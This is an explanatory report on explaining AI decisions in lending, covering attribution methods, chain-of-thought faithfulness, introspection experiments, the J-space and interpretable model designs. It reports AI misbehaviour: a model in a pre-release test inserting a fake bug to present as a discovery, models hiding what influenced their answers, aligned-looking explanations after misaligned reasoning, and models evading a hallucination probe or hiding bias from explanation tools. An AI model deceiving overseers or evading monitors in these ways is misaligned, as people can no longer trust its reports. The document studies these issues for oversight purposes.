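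Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset had seven inputs about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, which the models used to predict a risk score. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the 11 most important words. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when the inputs were patches of an image, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But disagreement seemed to grow with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model, so it may be worse for the systems that most need explaining. When the researchers showed data scientists conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the data scientists used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do.

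Some of this disagreement is harmless, because LIME describes the effect of small changes to the applicant's data, while SHAP compares her with other people. But both results appear as bar charts of "importance", so a loan officer who doesn't know the difference has no good reason to choose one over the other.

Even a single explanation method can give different explanations for models that make the same predictions. In a linear model, an input's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average, so it cannot reflect interactions between inputs. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) contrasts this with tree-based models, which can learn that two inputs matter in combination. A lender could replace one kind of model with the other, leave every decision unchanged and give its customers different reasons for those decisions.

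*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint with a computer-checked proof, shows that correlated inputs cause a similar problem. If income and savings rise together, one version of a lending model may rely on income and another, equally accurate, on savings. A ranking of inputs by importance can't be faithful to both versions and stay the same. Averaging over many retrained models makes the ranking stable but leaves income and savings roughly tied. The problem may not matter to an applicant, since only one version scored her, but it matters to anyone who reads the ranking as a fact about who repays loans.

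A lender could also use these methods to hide bias. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that people can build biased models whose LIME and SHAP explanations look fair. One weakness is that the methods query a model on artificial files, some of them unlike any real applicant's. A model that can detect such files could score them fairly and still discriminate against real people. A regulator would do better to compare how the model treats real applicants from different groups than to inspect the lender's charts.

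### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some common methods cannot reliably answer a question as basic as whether a higher income would raise or lower the applicant's score. Their theorem applies under three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Complete means that the credits add up to the score minus the average score over a baseline group. Linear means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both.
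- The input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline group includes some values outside the range that the question is about.
- The possible models are varied enough. For either answer to the question, they must include models that behave that way near the applicant and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose an examiner uses only the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls with income. By the theorem, the examiner's worst-case probabilities of recognising a rising model and of recognising a falling one add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

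If a model's only input is income, completeness requires the credit for income to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant who scores 20 points above average gets +20 for income, whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. For models with more inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues show that any local behaviour can occur with any attribution. They construct a model with the chosen pair by changing its behaviour far from the applicant until the credits match the chosen attribution.

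This is a worst-case result, so SHAP can still be right. For a linear model, it gives the right direction. But failures also occur outside contrived examples. In one family of simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against what happened when they changed an input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and simple measures of local sensitivity did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

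Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and looking at the result instead. They calculate that for a model with ten inputs and an output that can't jump suddenly, about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. That is feasible for a credit model, but the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together, and a language model reading a long file has far too many inputs.

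### Choosing the question first

Despite these results, the methods may still have a more modest use. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that an explanation summarizes a complicated function, much as a median summarizes a list of incomes. A median answers a particular question about incomes rather than explaining them in general, and economists know which questions it can't answer. On this view, a counterfactual is useful because it answers "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" People can read it without technical training, but it applies to only one person's file.

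Researchers have defined an input's importance in several ways, and the definitions are not equivalent. By contrast, when mathematicians tried to define what it means for a problem to be computable, several very different definitions turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that they had captured the idea. Because attribution methods lack this agreement, Bordt and colleagues advise starting with the question and choosing a measure that fits it. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether a model is fair should use a measure of fairness rather than infer fairness from SHAP assigning no credit to an applicant's sex.

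Günther and colleagues ask how much an explanation can reveal about a model. They start with every model that could have produced the applicant's score, then discard those that would have come with a different explanation. The explanation is informative only if the remaining set is less complex, which they measure by how well its members can fit random labels. "You scored 540 because the model gave you 540" is perfectly faithful but rules out none of the models. SHAP is also uninformative when the model could be any decision tree, and counterfactuals are uninformative when it could be any smooth function. Both become informative if the lender also guarantees that the model is simple or stable enough, for example that the tree is shallow or that the score can't change faster than a known rate.

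Günther and colleagues conclude that current methods of explaining a model from its inputs and outputs are hardly adequate for the AI Act's right to explanation. They suspect that any model these methods can usefully explain in every case must already be simple, so a lender might as well choose a simple model openly. Their standard is demanding, however, because it requires knowledge of the whole model. An applicant who only wants to reverse her own refusal doesn't need that knowledge, but an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats everyone else needs the lender's guarantee.

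An explanation can also be correct and still fail to help the person who reads it. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight versions of SHAP with 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 reviews of cases in areas such as credit and fraud. For each case, they decided whether there was a risk and rated their confidence. Compared with having no explanation, none of the versions reliably made them more accurate, or faster on the slowest cases. But three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50–60%. Accuracy depended far more on whether the model's score was right than on the explanation.

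The margins of error are wide enough to hide a modest gain in accuracy, and the study couldn't show whether analysts learn to use explanations better over months. But an explanation that makes reviewers more confident without making them more accurate does more harm than good as a safeguard. Standard automated tests would not have revealed this problem, because the versions that scored better on them were not clearer to the analysts. One of these tests removes the supposedly important inputs and checks how quickly the model becomes uncertain.

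Explanations need to be tested, because the ones people prefer may not be the ones that help them most. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) describes a study in which 43 people saw only the parts of an image that an explanation had marked as important, and tried to name the object. They chose the new method, MorphoSHAP, as the best explanation in 60% of trials and an older one, Grad-CAM, in 15%, but their guesses were slightly more accurate with Grad-CAM (92% against 90%). The task was also easier than predicting the model's next decision, because a person can recognise a dog from its ears without knowing when the model would mistake it for a wolf.

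## Can AI systems explain themselves?

The bank's scoring model produces only a number, so the explanation has to come from elsewhere. The bank's agent contains a language model, which can explain its own behaviour in writing. These explanations would be the easiest to get, since anyone who can type a question could have one in plain language within seconds. But a model can write a convincing account whether or not it matches what happened inside the network, so researchers have had to find ways to check such accounts.

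### Three kinds of self-explanation

A chain of thought is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a long one before they reply. In the bakery case, the agent might write that the supplier found no tax record, that the applicant may therefore owe tax, and that it should refuse the loan. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps match the reasoning the model actually used. One test is to cut the text short or insert a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the part that was removed or changed.

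A model can also answer the question "why did you do that?" after it has acted. A faithful answer names the factors that would have changed the decision had they been different. The model can reread its earlier text, but nothing forces its answer to match that text. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models can act on misaligned reasoning (reasoning that conflicts with what people want from them) and still give explanations that look aligned. So even a faithful chain of thought doesn't guarantee a faithful answer afterwards.

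A report on internal states is a model's claim about its own network, such as "I was unsure about the tax record". The claim has to be true, and the model has to make it because it is true. A model that writes "I was unsure" whenever a customer complains fails the second requirement, even though it will sometimes be right by accident.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, give a simple example of an unfaithful answer to "how did you get that?". They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95. Their attribution graph of the features behind the answer showed two parallel paths.

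- One path estimated the rough size of the sum. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to an entry in a memorised addition table, which gave a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method schools teach.

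Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, almost all of which presumably describe carrying the one. Its ability to add came from training that adjusted its connections until the sums came out right, whether or not any text described the resulting method.

The model's reply correctly proves that 36 and 59 make 95, but it doesn't describe how the model got that answer. This matters to anyone trying to predict the model's mistakes. Someone who believed the reply would expect errors mainly in sums that need a carry, but a poor estimate of the sum's rough size could put any answer out by ten.

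One arithmetic problem isn't enough to tell how often such mismatches occur. The graph also comes from a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

To measure faithfulness on a larger scale, researchers give a model a multiple-choice question, record its answer, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions that influence.

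Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint to test whether models acknowledge what changed their answers. When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured the wrong option, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The hints changed the answer as intended in 10,276 cases.

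For each of these cases, another AI model judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint. As a cruder measure, Young also searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for telltale words such as "professor". The table gives both results for eight of the models.

| Model | Judge finds the hint acknowledged in the reasoning | Telltale words in the reasoning | Telltale words in the final answer |
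|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 89.6% | 1.3% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

On the judge's measure, the other four models fell between 56% and 63%, and the average over all cases was 69.7%. Larger models were not reliably more faithful than smaller ones.

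DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain part of the gap. The model may also have changed between the studies, and the judges may have applied different standards. The choice of judge affects the scores. When Young replaced the single judge with a word search backed up by a panel of three other models, the average rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the score for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The word search counted any mention of the professor as an acknowledgement, while the single judge counted only reasoning that depended on the professor's opinion. Apparently the models often mentioned the professor but then wrote as if they had reached the answer independently. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some of the switches may be due to chance, which would make the models look less faithful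 than they are.

These percentages are therefore a poor guide to how faithful any model is in general, but comparing them across hints is more informative. Models acknowledged the hint about their own earlier answer 35.5% of the time, compared with 79.4% for a hint that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key. Someone reading the reasoning would be more likely to learn about an apparent breach of the rules than about ordinary deference.

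The gap between the last two columns matters more to the bank's customers, who would see the letter but not the reasoning. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. It may have a simpler cause, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves out nearly all the reasoning. In both cases, the applicant doesn't find out what influenced the decision. A regulator who wants to know should ask for the chain of thought as well as the letter.

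Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also appears without them. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be what determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for such inconsistencies in answers to standard test questions. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

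### Can a model detect a change in its own activity?

A report on internal states is harder to check, because the researcher needs to know what state the model is in. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by creating the state himself. For example, he recorded a Claude model's activations as it prepared to respond to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. The difference was a pattern that represented dust. In an unrelated conversation, he told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. In a follow-up, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the prompt adds that half the trials are controls with no injection.

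Lindsey sets four conditions for counting a report as introspection:

- It is accurate.
- It is grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may only be repeating what training taught it to write.
- The model gets there internally and doesn't infer its state by reading its own output, as it might if it noticed that it kept mentioning dust.
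- The model registers the state as its own before describing it. If an injection simply makes the word "love" more likely, the model may complete the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without having recognised anything.

Because of the last condition, he asked whether the model detected a thought, and not just what it was thinking about. To answer "yes", the model has to recognise that something is unusual, and he counted a success only if it did so before naming the concept. He regards this as indirect evidence for the condition and doesn't claim to have shown it.

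Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer. None of the standard commercial models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection, so guesswork can't easily explain that success rate. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so they weren't just making it agreeable.

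But the model missed the injection in about four trials out of five, even under conditions that Lindsey had chosen to suit it. In one failure, he injected "ocean" and the model answered that it detected nothing, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When he asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection. It also answered "yes" to this vaguer question 20% of the time when he had injected nothing. A customer's question to a bank's agent is likely to be at least as vague.

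Even in a successful trial, Lindsey could verify only that the model had detected something and named it correctly. The model often added details that it may have invented, such as that the thought felt like a gentle intrusion. This makes the reports hard to use, because a reader can't tell which parts to believe.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. So it was checking its earlier activity to decide whether it had meant the word. This shows that a report can depend on the model's internal state and still be wrong about where that state came from.

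### The J-space

If a model can report some of its internal states, it would help to know which ones. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in a model's activity that make the model ready to use a particular word, now or later. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. For every layer ℓ of the model, they calculated:

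J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the list of numbers that the model keeps for token *t* at layer ℓ, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The average runs over many tokens in 1,000 texts. In any single text, a pattern may affect the next word for reasons specific to that text, and averaging leaves the pattern's general tendency to bring up a word. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by *J*(ℓ) and apply the model's last step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words.

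When the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the list includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, similar swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

Usually only about 25 word patterns are meaningfully active at once. The J-space is the set of activations formed by combining a few of these patterns. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations but has most of the influence on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its representation of that item with that of another. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers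 in 59% of trials when they swapped only the part inside the J-space, and in 5% when they swapped only the much larger part outside it.

They also found a mechanism that may explain Lindsey's results. Some of the model's attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, specialise in carrying J-space content. When they switched off the 1% of heads that did this most, the model reported an injected concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads didn't reduce the rate.

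Much of what the model does lies outside the J-space. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they told it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model was using one representation of the language to write and another to answer questions about it.

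This is a serious problem for self-explanation. The answer "French" met Lindsey's condition of being grounded, since it depended on an internal state. But a different state governed the writing, so the answer revealed nothing about why the model wrote in Spanish. The same thing happened with line breaks. The model started new lines at about the right width, though the lens showed no count of characters. When the researchers asked for the count, number words appeared in the J-space and the model answered from those. Likewise, an agent that treats certain surnames differently out of something like habit might have no access to the cause when a customer asks about it, even if training has made it honest.

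Anthropic somewhat overstates the results in its summary of the research when it says that a model without its J-space "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Suppressing the strongest J-space patterns reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions with an unstated middle step, and it made the model worse at translation and writing sonnets. But the model still did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions from academic exams.

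The lens is also incomplete. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it shows almost nothing in the first third of the model's layers, perhaps because there is nothing to find or because it misses what is there. Nearly all the results come from the company that built the models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

Still, the J-space gives researchers something to compare with a model's own account. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug in software, decided to insert a fake one and planned to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" as it decided to add the bug, before any word suggesting deception appeared in its text. A match between the lens and the model's account would be weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the cause of the model's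 behavior could lie outside the J-space.

### Training a model to describe activations

A list of words is a crude explanation. Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models to take in activations, their own or another model's, and answer questions about them in sentences. An examiner could ask such a model what the bank's agent had inferred about an applicant, without knowing in advance which concept to look for.

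In training, researchers can mark the model's answers only if they already know what the activations contain, as when they come from a model that has just read a particular text. Examiners would want to use the trained model on activations whose content nobody knows, where it might give a plausible guess, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described how it added numbers. Researchers can use Lindsey's approach to check for this by altering the activations and seeing whether the description changes to match. Even if the model passed that check for known concepts, there would still be some doubt about its descriptions of unfamiliar ones.

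Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, though they hadn't trained this directly. Removing the newly learned concepts from its J-space largely undid the improvement, which suggests that the stated principles had come to play a real part in the model's decisions. The addition example shows that not every trained explanation plays such a part.

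### When a model needs to write things down

The hint tests may understate how informative chains of thought can be. A language model can follow a hint without writing about it, but a long calculation may require writing. The model has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, so if a task has too many steps to fit, it has to put the intermediate results in the text. On this argument, the chain of thought must be informative whenever the model can't do the task without it.

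Gurnee and colleagues provide some support. When they suppressed the J-space, the model got much worse at school mathematics problems if it had to answer at once, but its performance fell far less if it could write out the steps. They interpret this as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold internally. Similarly, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. Young also reports an argument by Baker and colleagues that the text is useful enough if it reliably reflects the behaviour a safety team cares about, even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation perfectly.

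The argument is sound, but it applies only to tasks that a particular model can't do without writing out steps. Claude Opus 4.5 can work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any, and the J-lens shows 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent in successive layers. As models become able to solve longer problems this way, the argument will cover fewer tasks. It also establishes only that the text contains the information the model needs, not that a person can follow it.

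The more important limit, at least for the bank's customers, is that the argument applies only to steps the agent needs to write down. An agent that has to reconcile forty documents will probably leave a useful record of how it did so, but it can mark down applicants from a certain district without writing anything about it, just as it can when it defers to a professor. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about long plans than about simple prejudices, which are the more common worry in lending. To find those prejudices, the bank would do better to change the district in copies of real applications and compare the decisions.

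Researchers define "monitorability" as how well someone can detect the behaviour that matters by reading what a model writes. It differs from faithfulness, because a chain of thought can be true in everything it includes and still omit the main factor. Meek and colleagues, cited by Young, found that monitorability varies sharply between model families. A bank that relies on reading its agent's reasoning would therefore have to retest monitorability each time it adopts a new model.

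## Can AI be built so that it needs less explaining afterwards?

The bank could avoid some of this testing by using a scoring model that people can read. Anyone with the applicant's file could then work out the score and see what would change it, without a separate explanation. It is less clear whether designers can make readable versions of systems that read documents and write letters, or whether firms would use them.

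### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that courts, hospitals and other bodies making high-stakes decisions should stop attaching explanations to opaque models and use readable models instead. Post-hoc explanations are unreliable, and Rudin gives a reason to expect this. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original model.

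Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. Using data from one Florida county, a program called CORELS found a model that was about as accurate and has only three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18–20, is aged 21–23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises:

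share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, CORELS includes an extra rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Short rules require fewer entries that could be mistyped, and they are easier to challenge. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error, and such errors have sometimes decided whether a person got bail. With the short list, a defendant can also see that being a young man counts against him, and his lawyer can object.

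Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, mainly when they use structured data with meaningful inputs, such as tables of ages, debts and past payments. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped more than the choice of algorithm, because it let the team find and correct faulty data and false assumptions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that the field developed around low-stakes tasks such as recognising handwriting and placing adverts, and that most people who use machine learning don't try to build an interpretable model.

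The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and that people could probably read it if the company published it. When three rules matched it, that showed the secret formula added no accuracy, but it left open whether a neural network would have predicted better. Rudin also cites other research in which standard machine-learning methods did no better than interpretable ones at this task, and she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a black box. That is a good reason for the bank to try a readable scorecard before a neural network.

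The bank's agent is harder to replace because it reads letters, forms and messages, and raw text has no ready-made columns for a rule to use. No short list of rules can tell from a supplier's message whether a tax record doesn't exist or the search failed. Rudin wrote before companies used large language models widely, and her evidence doesn't show that a readable model could do this work. Researchers have since tried to build readable structure into language models.

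### Routing decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first turns the input into scores for concepts that people have named, and the second uses only those scores to reach a decision:

input → concepts → decision

For a loan file, the concepts might include "steady income" and "tax record missing". If the second stage is a weighted sum, a loan officer can see how much each concept contributed, correct a wrong score and check whether the decision changes. Training penalises the model both for wrong decisions and for concept scores that don't match labels supplied in advance.

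The main weakness of this design is leakage. Concept scores are usually numbers, so "high debt" might be 0.71 for one applicant and 0.74 for another. Training rewards more accurate final decisions, so the model can learn to use these small differences to pass on other information, such as the applicant's district. The score labelled "high debt" then partly reflects where she lives. One remedy is to train the second stage on the correct concept labels, so it never learns to use the hidden signal. But a strict bottleneck discards useful information that has no label. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes hybrid designs that recover some of the lost performance by adding a second, unlabelled channel.

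*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which appears to be the largest language model of this kind. It has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), while the concept-based language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) have about 5–10 million.

The start-up Guide Labs built Steerling after labelling more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,000 concepts. Just before the model chooses a token *y*, its internal state is the sum of three parts, so the score for that token also has three parts:

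score(y) = k·w(y) + u·w(y) + ε·w(y)

Here *k* comes from the named concepts, and *u* comes from unnamed concepts that the model learned on its own. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports about 100,000 of these unnamed concepts. *ε* is the remainder that the concepts don't capture, and *w*(*y*) is a fixed pattern for the token.

The split is exact, but it explains less than it seems to. In the final model, concepts account for 89% of the total size of the contributions, but that figure combines *k* and *u*, so it doesn't show how much came from named concepts. Madsen and colleagues kept the remainder because the model performed too poorly in their tests without it. The concepts also come after the main network, so the split could show that "tax record missing" made the word "refuse" more likely, but not why the network activated that concept.

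A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts don't affect its decisions. Madsen and colleagues tested this by strengthening a concept inside the model and checking whether its text then expressed that concept. Late in the main training run, some less common concepts never appeared in the text, however much the researchers strengthened them. After extra training for this purpose, the average score for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2. On a measure that also counts fluency, the model scored 1.15, about the same as an earlier version had scored when researchers named the concept in the prompt. So the concepts do affect the output, but the design didn't provide reliable control without the extra training.

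The table compares Steerling's average test scores, in per cent, with those of open models of similar size. The second column shows scores for versions trained further to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version (seven tests) | Instruction version (six tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
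| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

None of these models is close to the best systems of 2026. But Madsen and colleagues say the other developers used roughly 2–16 times as much computing, so the gap can't be due entirely to interpretability. To isolate its effect, they trained smaller models with and without the concept stage on the same data. They found that the concept stage reduced performance slightly, and that the reduction didn't grow with scale.

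The size of the penalty for a frontier model remains uncertain. The concept stage makes up about 89% of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling, which makes the smallest concept models look unusually weak and the improvement with scale look unusually steep. Steerling did slightly worse than the trend from the small models predicted.

### Networks with most of their connections removed

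The network that feeds Steerling's concepts is as opaque as any other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the computation itself readable. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually fewer, until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the network.

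They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that did well on its own. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar prediction error. Removing a circuit made the model much worse at the task.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

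Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model write too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The successful prediction is strong evidence for the explanation, because the inputs that caused the errors had played no part in finding the circuit.

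The follow-up *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the remaining weights make sense individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100–1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to be nearly as efficient. They have also struggled to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher about a day.

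They therefore propose using sparse models to study ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write the other mark. It might be practical for developers to train a bridged model for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, though deception is much harder to define than a quotation mark.

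### Using interpretability during training

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes keeping ordinary networks but controlling what they learn, an approach it calls intentional design. Training uses a gradient, the direction in which to change a network's weights to reduce its error on an example. In Goodfire's demonstration, the example is basic maths written in pirate slang. Researchers measure how strongly the gradient pushes on each sparse-autoencoder feature. The feature labels suggest that the model would learn maths and pirate speech, along with incidental habits such as an encouraging tone.

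A developer might want a model to learn maths from its training without also learning to talk like a pirate. Removing the directions for pirate speech from the gradient doesn't work, because the model learns to represent it another way. Goodfire says it has algorithms that avoid this problem, though so far they mostly shape fairly simple behaviour.

Training a model against an interpretability tool can make the tool unreliable. Suppose a probe detects when a model is making something up, and training penalises the model each time it does. The model can avoid the penalty by making up less, or by changing its internal activity so that the probe no longer detects when it does so. In the second case, developers see the measured rate of hallucination fall, but can no longer rely on the probe to detect the hallucinations that remain.

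Goodfire addresses this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The new model then can't avoid the penalty by changing its internal activity, so it has to change what it writes. Goodfire reports that this method reduced hallucinations and held up over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe still worked on the new model afterwards. This is encouraging, but it is a company's account of its own method. A model might also learn to write falsehoods that the probe can't detect from the frozen copy's activity.

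Amodei has proposed using interpretability to test finished models, which requires tools that training hasn't made unreliable. Goodfire suggests using quick tools during training and slower, more thorough ones for the final test. It concedes that many tools share assumptions about how networks represent concepts, which limits how independent the second set can be of the first. Before accepting a test result that shows no problems, a regulator should therefore ask which tools the developer used in training.

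### Designing the whole system

A group of AI models might not be readable even if each model in it were. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as system behaviour that nobody can deduce from the individual components. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, AI agents that trade electricity move as a herd and make the market volatile. In another, interacting agents in a welfare system end up scoring citizens implicitly.

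Engineers and regulators can still make such systems easier to investigate. The table applies five design rules to the bakery case.

| Design rule | Effect in the bakery case | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write to one another in plain language | An investigator can read the exchange about the tax record | What happened, and partly why |
| Nobody can secretly alter the action log | The bank can't rewrite the record after a complaint | What happened |
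| Every agent has an identity tied to a responsible firm | The applicant can find out whose agent sent the reply | Who can change it |
| Agents exchange only fixed types of message | "No record exists" and "the search failed" become different replies | Why, and what would change the decision |
| Rules limit how much systems depend on one another | One vendor's mistake can't cut off credit to a whole region | What would change the outcome for the region |

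A program can protect a log by adding to each entry a short code computed from that entry and the previous code. Changing an old entry then changes every later code, so an outsider who has a copy of the latest code can detect the change. But this method doesn't detect a false reason that the agent recorded in the first place.

Plain language has a similar limit, since a model's written reasons can leave out what influenced it. Plain language may also be slower than shorthand, so developers who reward only speed would discourage it.

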